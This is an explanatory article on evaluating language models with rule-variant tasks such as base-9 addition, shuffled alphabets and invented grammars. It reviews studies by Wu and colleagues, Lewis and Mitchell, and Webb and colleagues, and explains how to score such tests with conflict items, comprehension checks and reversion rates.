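# Testing whether language models follow stated rules when familiar conventions are changed

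## What a changed rule can reveal

27 + 62 is 89 in base 10, the everyday number system, but 100 in base 9. Researchers give language models pairs of questions like this to find out how far a model's skill at a task depends on the usual conventions. They take a task the model does well, change one convention, state the new rule in the prompt and compare the scores. The best-known form of the method comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* by Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), published in 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. Addition is its simplest case. Others include chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start, and a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) took its addition template from that study.

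Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right, so a column carries when it reaches nine. In the base-9 sum 27 + 62, the units column is 7 + 2, which makes nine, so the units digit is 0 and 1 carries. The next column is 2 + 6 plus the carried 1, which also makes nine, so its digit is 0 and 1 carries again, giving 100. Converting to base 10 gives the same result. 27 becomes 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, 62 becomes 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and their sum is 81, which is 100 in base 9. The base-10 answer, 89, is not a valid base-9 numeral because it contains the digit 9. Some sums have the same answer in both bases, such as 12 + 34 = 46, where no column reaches nine, so a test needs items for which the two rules give different answers.

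A language model takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, piece by piece. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models such as the company's own, Claude, learn their strategies from large amounts of data instead of having them programmed by hand. Most of that learning happens in pretraining, the long first phase, when the model is trained to predict an enormous body of text. After training, a user steers the model with a prompt, the text to which it responds.

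Nearly all the addition in ordinary text is in base 10, though the base is rarely mentioned. Base 10 is the *default rule* for addition, meaning the convention that most text assumes for the task. A model's *prior* is its tendency, learned in pretraining, to answer by the default rule. A *stated rule* is one that the prompt explicitly tells the model to follow, such as "the numbers are in base 9". A *rule variant* replaces one default rule with a stated rule and leaves the rest of the task unchanged. Wu and colleagues call these variants "counterfactual tasks", a name that has caused some confusion.

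### Recall and procedure in base 10

Suppose a model answers 89 to the base-10 question. It may have used a procedure that works for any two numbers, or it may have repeated "27 + 62 = 89" from its training text. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, few enough for a large model to memorize their sums. *Learning to Execute* (2014), which trained an earlier kind of neural network to predict the output of computer programs, pointed out that a network could memorize every two-digit sum, then add longer numbers two digits at a time and score well without having the correct algorithm. The paper suggested that a big discrepancy between the training data and the test data would expose this.

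The longer the numbers in a sum, the less likely it is that a model could be recalling the answer from training. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, searched about 2.6 million public training records for the model Olmo 3. The search found 76 of 98 two-digit test sums, one of 98 four-digit sums (9999 + 1 = 10000) and no six-digit sums. It covered only post-training, the later phases that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, so the true overlap may be larger. There are 10 billion possible five-digit addition questions, according to *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), and no training text contains more than a tiny fraction of them. Even at three digits, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, found only 17 of its 2,000 test additions in the training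 data.

A problem can be familiar even if the training data contains no verbatim copy of it. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 correctly answered 99999999 for 12345678 + 87654321, then gave the same answer for 12345678 + 8765432, which equals 21111110. The first sum is a common showpiece on the internet. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) studied familiarity systematically by counting how often the numbers in a problem occur near one another in pretraining data. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of the early research, reports that accuracy on arithmetic correlates strongly with such counts.

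A model could answer 89 in base 10 either by recalling a stored answer or by calculating it. The base-9 question distinguishes these explanations because the stored answer is now wrong, while a procedure that takes the base as an input produces 100.

### A task as a function under a world

Wu and colleagues put the idea into a simple notation. A task is a function

f_w : X → Y

which takes an input x to an output y under a world w. The world is the set of conditions that hold while the function does its work: the number base in arithmetic, or in Python the position from which lists count and the order in which operations apply. Let f be addition and x the pair (27, 62). Then f_w(x) is 89 when w is base 10 and 100 when w is base 9, with the task and the input unchanged. The default world is whatever set of conditions lies behind most instances of the task in text.

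The model's own version of the function is

h(f, w, x) = the y′ with the highest P(y′ | prompt_f(f, x), prompt_w(w)).

One part of the prompt describes the task and the item, and another describes the world. The answer h is the one the model assigns the highest probability, or in practice an approximation to it. The test compares h under the default world with h under the altered world.

In this notation, "generalization" can mean handling new inputs x or handling a new w. Ordinary machine learning tests draw new x and hold w fixed, while a rule variant changes w. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) held w fixed when it modified twenty mathematics problems that its model had answered correctly and compared accuracy before and after. The results suggested little memorization of the problems. But the modified problems obeyed the same mathematics as the originals,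 so a model could pass using methods that work only in the default world. New inputs are also hard to guarantee when the training text is scraped from the web and may contain the test.

The changed rule only has to be rarer in pretraining text than the default. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base-9 addition is not new, and they do not claim that pretraining text lacks it. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, had earlier used bases 3 and 19 for much the same reason, to test whether pretraining helped with addition by more than memorization. A good score is stronger evidence of generality when the rule is rarer. Programmers use base 16 every day, so a good score in base 16 is weaker evidence than a good score in base 9.

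### From a lower score to a conclusion

If the default task and its variant are equally hard for anyone with a general procedure, a model using such a procedure should score about equally on both. If the model understands the stated rule but scores lower on the variant, at least part of its default score came from something tied to the default rule.

The assumption that most often causes trouble is that the original and changed tasks are equally difficult. For example, 27 + 62 needs no carry in base 10 but two in base 9. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base-9 sums have more digits on average, that base 11 requires an extra digit symbol, and that there may be no objective measure of difficulty. Testers can reduce the problem by choosing items carefully, but they cannot simply define the two tasks as equally difficult.

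The premise that the model understands the changed rule matters because a model that overlooks the words "in base 9" will give the base-10 answer, 89. That is an error in reading the prompt rather than in adding. Wu and colleagues therefore include a comprehension check, an easier question such as which integer follows a given one in base 9.

The drop in score doesn't by itself show that a model went back to the default rule, because a score counts every wrong answer alike. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) reports a model that added 411 and 421200 in base 5 and gave 422211. The right answer is 422111. Base-10 addition would have given 421611, so the model had not gone back to the default. It carried, as base 5 requires, and got one digit wrong. By contrast, *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* prints a response to 66 + 50 in base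 7 that presents its work as base-7 addition but ends at 116, the base-10 sum. A wrong answer that would have been right under the default rule is called a *reversion error*. It is much better evidence that a model is falling back on the default rule than a slip in one column, though faulty carrying can also produce a single match by accident.

Another response to the same sum got it right by converting the numbers to base 10 (48 and 35), adding them to get 83, and converting back to 146. This method is legitimate, but it means that a correct base-7 answer can rest on base-10 addition, with the stated rule used only in the conversions. Success on a variant is therefore good evidence that the model can follow the stated rule, but weaker evidence that its adding is independent of base 10. A model that adds in base 10 must also convert the total back to base 7. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably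 Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) asks for 5 + 6 in base 7, where the correct answer is 14, and gives no credit for leaving the total as the decimal 11.

One objection to these tests is that the outcome is trivial, because a model will obviously do better on what it has seen more often. Wu and colleagues grant the parallel with the familiar gap between training and test scores, but reply that an ideal learner would form a general concept of addition and apply it under new conditions. Their reply seems right for this purpose. Anyone who finds the drop obvious has already accepted that a base-10 score overstates the general skill, which many readers of benchmark scores have not. MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024), a lay account of the study, compares models with calculators and computers, which add reliably in any base.

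The comparison with people is more awkward, because most adults would be slower and less accurate in base 9 than in base 10, yet nobody concludes that they cannot add. Wu and colleagues respond with the distinction linguists draw between competence and performance. They hypothesize that people may do worse under time pressure but can adapt when they have ample time to reason and revise. This implies that a fair test must also give the model enough opportunity to work through the problem, and they acknowledge that it is debatable whether their test did.

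"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested four models in 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2). They mostly beat chance on the variants but did consistently worse than on the default tasks. Models that were stronger on the default were usually stronger on the variant, which suggests that some skill transfers. GPT-4's accuracy fell much less with longer sums in base 10 than in other bases, as one would expect if memory were helping. Although its title poses a choice, the paper concludes that reasoning and reciting are "not a dichotomy" and can coexist on a continuum.

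Studies of what happens inside models suggest that even a continuum between memorizing answers and applying an algorithm may be too simple. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced how several models, chiefly Llama3-8B, answer short arithmetic prompts, and found a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a table of memorized answers. For 226 − 68, one unit in the network responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range slightly more likely. The combined effect of many such units produces 158. Anthropic found something similar in Claude, where one path estimates the rough size of a sum while another works out its last digit. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, so a model's own account of its method cannot establish how it reached an answer.

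Shortcuts like these work for sums that a model has never seen, but they can still fail in a new base. For example, a learned path that produces a final 9 from the last digits 7 and 2 is right for every such sum in base 10 but wrong in base 9. A model can therefore do a good deal of real computation and still score lower on the variant, so a drop alone does not show that it memorized its answers.

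### Other tests that share the name

"Counterfactual" has an older use in the study of cause and effect, where it describes questions such as whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's framework, one answers by inferring the hidden circumstances of the case from what happened, changing the one fact in question, and working out the result. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) gives language models a simplified version of this task. The prompt lists pairs of inputs and outputs, points to one pair, and asks for the output that would have gone with a different input. The laws of the situation stay the same, and the model must carry over what was particular to the observed case. A base-9 sum has a changed rule and no observed case, so the model only has to apply the rule.

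The two senses are related. Wu and colleagues note that one can informally view a change of w as an intervention in Pearl's sense, and some benchmarks combine the two. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) treats sums such as 14 + 57 = 73 in base 8 as counterfactual versions of base-10 sums, and puts them in the same collection as questions about how a picture's caption would change if the grass in it became a deer. An average score over such a collection mixes two abilities, so it doesn't show how well a model follows a stated rule.

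Other prompts contradict a fact that the model learned in pretraining. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that examine the inner workings of models, includes the prompt "Salmon meat is yellow. What color is salmon meat?" with yellow as the correct choice. Like a base-9 question, this prompt conflicts with pretraining, but the model needs only to copy the answer from the prompt, whereas the base-9 question does not contain its answer, 100.

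The boundary is not perfectly sharp. One of Wu and colleagues' tasks asks for a deduction from false premises: if corgis are reptiles and reptiles are plants, are corgis plants? The premises contradict stored facts, but the usual rules of logic still apply. The model must still draw the conclusion, which puts the task closer to the base-9 sum than to the yellow salmon. Its weakness, which the sum does not share, is that a model could replace "reptiles" with "mammals" and "plants" with "animals", solve the familiar version, and answer correctly without reasoning from the false premises.

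## How a fair test is built and scored

A fair test starts with a default task that the model already does well. If the model fails at the ordinary version, changing the rule can barely lower its score, and the lack of change can be mistaken for robustness. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran into this problem in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which used letter-string analogies. In these puzzles, the solver sees one string of letters change and makes the matching change to another. If abcd becomes abce, most people turn ijkl into ijkm. On simple puzzles, OpenAI's GPT models lost accuracy when the alphabet was in an unfamiliar order, while people's accuracy held steady. On the hardest puzzles, which add three complications such as reversed order or distracting letters, people averaged 26% and GPT-4 about 20%, and reordering the alphabet hardly changed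 either score. GPT-4's accuracy on those puzzles was too low to show whether it depends on the usual alphabet.

The tester then changes one rule and leaves the rest alone. In *Response*, an early critique of claims about GPT-3's skill at analogies, Hodel and West (2023) shuffled the alphabet and also widened the step between letters, so that a letter might be followed by the one two places later. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) kept the shuffled alphabet but tested the two step sizes separately. People and GPT-4 both did worse with the wider step, so a score on puzzles with both changes combines the effects of the two.

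Matching the difficulty of the two versions often means using different items for each. A good base-10 match for 27 + 62 in base 9 is 28 + 72, because both sums carry twice and have the answer 100 in their own base.

### Checking that the model has understood the rule

A comprehension check must be easy but still depend on the stated rule. Wu and colleagues put the requirement in the notation they use for tasks. If g is the easy task and x′ its input, then

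g_stated(x′) ≠ g_default(x′).

A check question must have different answers under the familiar and changed rules, or it can't detect a model that ignored the prompt. "Which number comes after 8?" works for base 9, because the answer is 10 there and 9 in base 10. "Which number comes after 5?" has the same answer in both bases, so it wouldn't work. The check must also state the rule in the same words as the main question, because it tests whether the model understood those words. Wu and colleagues checked a chess variant with knights and bishops swapped by asking where those pieces start. For upside-down drawings, they told the model to add a straight line at the top of the canvas and looked at where it appeared.

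An average over poorly chosen checks can hide a failure. In Lewis and Mitchell (2024), *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, the prompt showed an alphabet with some letters moved and asked which letter came before a given one. When two letters had moved, GPT-3.5 got all 147 unaffected pairs of neighbours right, but only 49% of the 28 pairs that included a moved letter. Pooling all 175 would have given about 92%, which looks like a pass. Lewis and Mitchell found the failure by reporting the two groups separately.

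Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually passed their checks and that the other models sometimes did not. They argued that even when a model failed the check, the drop in its score was often large enough to suggest that its skill was tied to the default. In arithmetic, for example, scores fell from near-perfect to near-zero. That argument is weak because a model that ignored the words "in base 9" would also score near zero on items where the two bases give different answers. When a model fails the check, a low score on the main task shows that it did not follow the rule, but does not show whether it could have.

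Passing the check is also limited evidence that a model will follow the rule throughout a task. Wu and colleagues relied on intuition to choose the easy tasks used as checks, and for most of the main tasks they ran the check in a separate query. A model can correctly answer what follows 8 in base 9 when that is the only question and still stop applying the rule halfway through a sum.

### Conflict items and the size of the drop

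A conflict item is one whose correct answer changes with the rule. Of the 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit base-9 numbers, 1,260, or about 24%, give the same digits when added in base 9 and in base 10, so they are not conflict items. If a tester draws pairs at random, a model that ignores the rule and adds in base 10 will still get about a quarter of them right.

A letter problem can also fail to test the changed rule. In one of Lewis and Mitchell's prompts, b and u have traded places in the alphabet. The model is shown aucd changing to auce and has to change ijkl in the same way. The answer is ijkm in both this alphabet and the ordinary one, so a model can get it right without using the new order.

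Take an invented test of 100 items, of which 20 have the same answer under both rules. A model gets those 20 right and 40 of the others. Its overall score is 60%, but on the 80 conflict items it scores 40/80, or 50%. If a is the share of items on which the rules agree, c is the score on conflict items, and the model gets every agreeing item right, then

overall score = a + (1 − a)c = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

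A model that ignored the rule completely would still score 20% overall. On the conflict items it would score zero.

The default-variant gap measures how much accuracy the change of rule costs:

gap = (share correct under the default rule) − (share correct on matched items under the stated rule).

If the invented model gets 95% of matched default items right, its gap on the conflict items is 45 points. Scoring it on the whole set would shrink the gap to 35 points, only because a fifth of the items cannot reveal the failure.

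For a conflict item x, write d(x) for the default answer, s(x) for the answer under the stated rule and m(x) for the model's answer when the prompt states the rule. Then

reversion rate = (number of conflict items with m(x) = d(x)) ÷ (number of conflict items).

Suppose that of the invented model's 40 wrong answers, 26 match the default answer, 10 are wrong in other ways and 4 contain no readable answer. The reversion rate is 26/80, or 32.5%, and reversions make up 26/40, or 65%, of the errors. A second model might also get 40 conflict items wrong but revert on only two of them. The two models have the same gap, but only the first shows much sign of falling back on the old rule.

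### Running the items with the rule deleted

The tester next runs the same conflict items without the sentence that states the rule, to measure the prior directly. If the invented model gives the default answer to 76 of the 80 items without the rule and to 26 with it, then stating the rule moved the model off the default on at least 50 items. If it gave the default answer to only 30 items without the rule, it would be weak at the task even under the default convention, and most of its errors would need another explanation.

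The deletion run also exposes flaws in the items. If the model often gives the stated-rule answer even without the rule, something else in the prompt is revealing that answer, such as a worked example that the tester forgot to remove.

Deleting the instruction works only for items that make sense without it. Anyone who sees 27 + 62 with no stated base will add in base 10, but the string aucd has no obvious order in the ordinary alphabet. For their default puzzles, Lewis and Mitchell kept the instruction, printing the ordinary alphabet and calling it "fictional" so that the default and altered prompts had the same form. This rules out the possibility that a model loses accuracy merely because the altered prompt is longer or stranger. It doesn't show what the model would have done without a printed alphabet, so a thorough test would use both methods.

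### Sorting the answers

Sorting the answers to conflict items into four classes recovers much of what a single score throws away.

| Class | Example for 27 + 62 in base 9 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | The model followed the rule, by adding in base 9 or by converting to base 10 and back |
| Reversion | 89 | The default rule produced the answer, so the stated rule had no hold on the result |
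| Novel error | 80, from forgetting the carried 1 | The model attempted something other than plain base-10 addition and slipped in the working |
| Unreadable | No final number | The model failed to deliver an answer, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the rule |

The comprehension check helps show why a model made a reversion error. If the model failed the check, it probably never took in the rule, but if it passed, it understood the rule and did not apply it. Wu and colleagues show both a reversion error and a novel error among GPT-4's drawings. When asked for an upside-down house, GPT-4 passed the check but drew the house upright. It did transform some other objects, but simplified them or drew them badly.

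When a task has only two possible answers, testers can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model reverted to the usual rules or made some other error. If the question is whether a chess opening is legal, and the usual and altered rules disagree, any wrong answer is the one the usual rules give. A model that guesses at random will appear to revert half the time. Testers need either a task with many possible wrong answers or a reversion rate well above what guessing would produce.

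Discarding unreadable answers can bias the result. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for drawing code, 99% of its programs were syntactically valid under the default condition, compared with 62% for upside-down drawings. The altered instruction seems to have caused many of the broken programs, so dropping them would leave the cases GPT-3.5 handled best. It is safer to count unreadable answers as failures and report how many there were.

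### The objection that the variant is harder

Even after all of this, a tester may face the objection that the altered task is harder, so any solver would do worse. Wu and colleagues concede this for one of their music tasks, which asks for a particular note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. A model that has stored the tune as a pattern of intervals can produce the note equally well in any key, but one that recalls the note in the usual key must then shift it, and this extra step makes the altered task harder.

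Wu and colleagues reply that taking the two-step route may itself be a sign of dependence on the usual key. This seems right but incomplete. The model needs the extra step only because its knowledge is in the wrong form, but musicians often transpose this way too, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody would say that musicians can only recite. The size of the drop therefore reflects both how reliably the model performs the second step and how narrow its stored knowledge is.

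Two kinds of evidence can separate difficulty from familiarity. The first is performance on a variant that looks harder but is more common. Base 16 is more common than base 11 but needs six extra digit symbols instead of one. All four models that Wu and colleagues tested did better in base 16, whereas difficulty alone would predict better results in base 11. The second is the pattern of errors. Extra difficulty should scatter wrong answers, while reverting to the default should make them cluster on d(x).

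### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

The objection was central to a debate about letter-string analogies. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had claimed in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy. GPT-3 beat the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of letter-string puzzle.

Lewis and Mitchell tested whether that ability persisted when the alphabet changed. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, made seven alphabets at each level, and wrote 420 puzzles per level, plus 420 with the ordinary alphabet. Another 40 puzzles used invented alphabets of non-letter symbols. Overall, people scored 75.3%, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. Those averages include the ordinary alphabet, so how accuracy changed as more letters moved matters more. People's accuracy stayed roughly constant, while the models' accuracy fell, and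 fell sharply again on the symbols.

Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles, unlike the originals, require counting. To see how far one letter is from another in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to find both in the list and count, and language models of that period were bad at counting. In the journal version of their reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) tested this with a completely shuffled alphabet. GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the puzzles. A version that could write and run its own code did about as well as people, with no statistically detectable difference. When told not to run code, that version fell back to 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step without code helped a little but left it well below people. When asked only for the distance between two letters, which ranged from two places back to two places forward, GPT-4 was right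 10.8% of the time.

In their 2024 version, the code-running GPT-4 got nine out of ten puzzles wrong when the task involved extending a sequence with a step of two. It used code to measure the step only in the puzzle it got right. In the other nine, it assumed the step was one.

The counting explanation fits this evidence well, but it fits Lewis and Mitchell's data less well. In their comprehension check, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99% of the time, even for letters that had moved, and the previous letter at least 93% of the time. A solver that can do this can complete a one-step puzzle without further counting, provided it recognizes that the step is one. GPT-4 may have had trouble recognizing that. The results on the symbol alphabets are harder to reconcile with the counting explanation. The models scored lowest on these alphabets, even though they had only ten symbols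 and so left little to count. However, the sample was small, with 40 puzzles of two types.

Lewis and Mitchell's longer study includes a test that doesn't involve counting through a list. They took grids of digits with one cell missing and moved the gap from its usual place at the bottom right. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. When asked, GPT-4 had correctly located the gap in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected the accuracy of either GPT-4 or people. Because GPT-4 generates text from left to right, it may continue a grid from its end more easily than it fills a gap in the middle. If so, the drop reflects a habit about format more than a failure to recognize the pattern.

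Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Webb and colleagues ask whether a model can reason by analogy, so they treat poor counting as a distraction to remove. Lewis and Mitchell ask whether a skill shown on the ordinary alphabet carries over to another alphabet, which is more relevant to testing stated rules. A model that has memorised each letter's neighbours but can't work them out from a printed list depends on the default order, however good it is at analogies. The code experiment helps to locate that dependence in how the model handles the list.

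Webb and colleagues anticipate the objection that their model, which could run code, cheated by converting letters into numbers to make the problem a familiar one. They answer that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones. The same argument applies to a model that adds in base 9 by converting to base 10.

Neither side counted reversion errors, which would be the most direct evidence about the prior. Lewis and Mitchell manually sorted about 160 wrong answers from each of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and 184 from people. They noticed that both models sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the printed one, but they gave no separate figure for those errors. They included them in a broader category of misapplied rules, which made up about a third of the models' errors.

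Their sorting also shows a problem specific to analogies, which have no single right answer. If abcd becomes abce, then ijke is a defensible answer for ijkl, because the rule could be "replace the last letter with e". Such alternative rules accounted for 39% of people's errors and 22% of GPT-4's. In Webb and colleagues' 2024 version, GPT-4 could run code and missed all 20 puzzles about repairing a sequence, but 16 of those misses followed a valid alternative rule. Addition in base 9 is a cleaner test because each problem has only one right answer.

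### How people do on the same items

Hodel and West used human scores only to check that the puzzles were valid, not as evidence for or against GPT-3's ability. If people can solve both versions about equally well, the altered version is at least not unreasonable.

Lewis and Mitchell's participants met that standard on simple puzzles but had more trouble with harder ones. In the longer study, their average fell from 75.4% on simple puzzles to 35.8% with one added complication, and combining a complication with a symbol alphabet lowered their scores substantially more. Lewis and Mitchell's online participants did better on the ordinary simple puzzles than the undergraduates in the original study, so whether GPT-3 outperformed people depended partly on which group it was compared with.

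The letter-string studies don't test Wu and colleagues' suggestion that people can adapt if they have long enough, because neither team varied the time. Lewis and Mitchell expected their 14 puzzles to take 20 to 30 minutes in the longer study, and Webb and colleagues' six puzzles took ten minutes at most. The results show that untrained people can follow a new alphabet at a relaxed pace, but not whether they could adapt to base 9, where most adults would have to work against years of practice with base 10.

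Wu and colleagues suggest that worked examples in the prompt can give a model something like extra time. They gave GPT-4 up to 16 examples of addition with the steps written out. The gap narrowed but remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16, and the benefit was levelling off by the sixteenth example. But GPT-4 was a 2023 model, and sixteen examples are a poor substitute for the long working that reasoning models now do before they answer. Wu and colleagues also argue that human performance need not be the standard, since imitating people is not the main goal for these systems.

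### Whether the model has met the variant before

Nobody outside the companies that train the largest models knows exactly how often a variant appeared in the training text. Wu and colleagues point out that any exposure to a variant makes the gap between performance on the familiar rule and on the variant look smaller than it would be for a rule the model had never seen. For example, when they asked GPT-4 for finger positions on guitars with altered tunings, it did best on drop-D, which many guitarists use.

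Publishing a test makes the problem worse, since later models may be trained on its items. Webb and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 whose training data ran to December 2023, four months after Hodel and West released the shuffled-alphabet puzzles. In the 2024 version of their reply, they gave the code-running model puzzles in a newly shuffled alphabet, and its performance barely changed. They also tested an older GPT-4 without code, whose training data ended in April 2023, and it did about as badly as the newer one without code. Memory of the published puzzles therefore doesn't explain why GPT-4 succeeded with code or why it failed without it. Wu and colleagues also released their items in 2023, so anyone testing a current model would do better to generate new ones.

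### Rules with no familiar rival

Models also fail to follow stated rules that compete with no default. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a randomly generated grammar in the prompt and asked whether the grammar could produce a given string. A grammar here is a list of replacement rules, for example S becomes A B, A becomes C D, B becomes E F, and C, D, E and F become the symbols t43, t51, t66 and t72. Starting from S, this grammar produces t43 t51 t66 t72 and nothing else, so the right answer for t51 t43 t66 t72 is no. Ordinary text gives a model no habit about which symbols t51 may follow.

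The benchmark has 200 grammars, with up to 500 rules that expand one placeholder into two, and strings of up to 50 symbols. Guessing scores 50%. Petty and colleagues tested eight models in April and May 2025. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best, with 70.4%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 63.4%, o4-mini 59.2%, and three small open models just below 50%. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all eight fell to chance or below as the number of expansion rules approached 500. Newer models may do better, but these results show that a model can fail to follow stated rules even when no familiar convention conflicts with them.

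Petty and colleagues then used GPT-5 to classify the written reasoning of three GPT-4.1 models as either a real derivation or a guess from surface features such as the string's length. Guesses increasingly replaced derivations as strings grew longer. The amount of reasoning text also peaked early, at around a tenth of the limit, and then shrank, although a correct method needs more steps for longer strings. OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their output shrank in the same way, so the researchers infer that these models also switched to guessing. Training two of the smaller models directly on examples with the correct answers brought no significant improvement, which suggests that misunderstanding the task was not their main problem.

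The rule can be much simpler than a grammar. Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, showed 126 model variants a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were. They disabled tools, so the models could not count with code. The test starts at a length L of 32 and draws 16 true counts x₁ to x₁₆ at random from within 20% of L. If the model answers x̂₁ to x̂₁₆, its error is

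error = (1/16) Σ |x̂ₖ − xₖ| / L.

If the model's error is below 5%, the test moves on to longer rows; if it is higher, the test goes back to search for the longest row the model can handle, called its Stable Counting Capacity. Answering L every time would give an average error of about 10%, so a rough sense of length is not enough to pass. However, a model can still pass with small mistakes.

Every model could count correctly only up to a limit, which was far below the length of text it could accept. Newer models often had higher limits. The failures were abrupt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted correctly up to a point and then jumped to figures such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true count was far from those figures. Reasoning versions often used several times as much text as their plain counterparts for little or no gain. About 5% of outputs (501 of 9,797) contained no valid single number,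 and the models instead returned blanks, repeated the prompt or produced stray code. Testers should not assume that an unreadable answer is just a formatting fault, because it can be a sign that the model lost track of the procedure.

The round numbers reflect a learned preference of a sort, since these models tend to write them when their count fails. But no rival rule makes 500 the answer for a row of 340 letters, so a tester should class these answers as novel errors, not reversions.

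These results somewhat weaken the explanation that a gap comes from the prior. Part of any drop may come from the general difficulty of following written instructions, and a tester can estimate that part by adding a rule of similar length and complexity that doesn't conflict with a familiar convention. Suppose the invented model scores 95% under the default, 80% under such a neutral rule and 50% on the conflict items. If the neutral rule is as hard as the variant, 15 points of the 45-point gap reflect the difficulty of following any new rule, and the remaining 30 reflect interference from the old one. Lewis and Mitchell's symbol alphabets come close to a neutral rule, because the symbols have no customary order. The GPT models did worse on them than on reordered letters, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused much of their difficulty.

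How much of a failure can be attributed to limited capacity depends on the length of the task. The grammar and counting failures appear when a model must apply many rules or repeat one many times. Adding two-digit numbers in base 9 involves only one changed rule and two columns, which leaves much less room for error. If a model can manage a short derivation from an invented grammar but gives the base-10 answer, 89, for 27 + 62 in base 9, it probably has not run out of capacity.

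## Arithmetic with other bases, digits and operators

In 2023, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16, with 1,000 random sums for each. Outside base 10, they kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so adding in base 10 would always give a wrong answer. GPT-4 got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 but 38.6% in base 9.

The prompt included the base, a list of its digits and an addition problem. One problem was 59 + 37 in base 11, where the letter A stands for ten. In the units column, 9 + 7 makes sixteen, which is one eleven and five ones, so we write 5 and carry 1. The next column is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95, compared with 96 in base 10.

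Wu and colleagues asked for the two-digit sums both with and without an instruction to think step by step. They also gave GPT-4 longer sums, and prompts that began with worked examples. Its scores, in percent, were:

| Test | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, plain question | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Two digits, step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
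| Three digits, step by step | 56.8 | 32.2 | 87.1 | 24.2 | 33.2 |
| Four digits, step by step | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Two digits, 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

The comprehension check asked which number follows a given one. For each base, half of the 200 questions used numbers ending in the base's highest digit, where finding the next number requires a carry. The other half used numbers ending in 0, where the answer is the same in every base. A model that ignored the stated base could therefore score 50% in bases 8 and 9. GPT-4 scored 90% in base 9, so it got at least 80 of the 100 carrying questions right.

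The check separates weaker models that disregard the stated base from those that can count in it but rarely add correctly. Google's PaLM-2 scored 53.5% on the base-9 check and almost zero on the base-9 sums, as one would expect if the words "base 9" had no effect on it. GPT-3.5 scored 96.5% on the base-8 check, which involves counting past a carry, but only 12.6% on the base-8 sums, even when working step by step.

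### What GPT-4's scores suggest about memorization

GPT-4 did better on two-digit sums in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Wu and colleagues link this "memorization-like effect" to how common each base is in text. If GPT-4 had been making small adjustments to a base-10 method, one might expect it to do best in the bases nearest 10. The other three models showed the same pattern without step-by-step prompts. With those prompts, the one exception was Claude, which scored 1.4% in base 8 and 4.0% in base 11.

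Greater exposure to base 8 could have given GPT-4 either memorized sums or a better-practised procedure, and the ranking of the bases is consistent with both. Asking for steps lowered GPT-4's base-8 score from 82.3% to 60.2% but raised its scores in bases 9, 11 and 16, which favours memorized sums. Wu and colleagues suggest that similar drops elsewhere in their results may occur because a model has memorized answers without learning how to derive them, and so makes more errors when it has to write out the derivation.

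The gap between base 10 and the other bases was also wider for longer sums. In base 11 it grew from 41.7 points with two digits to 74.5 with four, and in base 16 from 24.2 to 74.3. In bases 8 and 9 it narrowed a little at three digits, because GPT-4's base-10 score fell by 11 points, and then widened at four. Wu and colleagues take the wider gap for longer sums as another sign of memorization.

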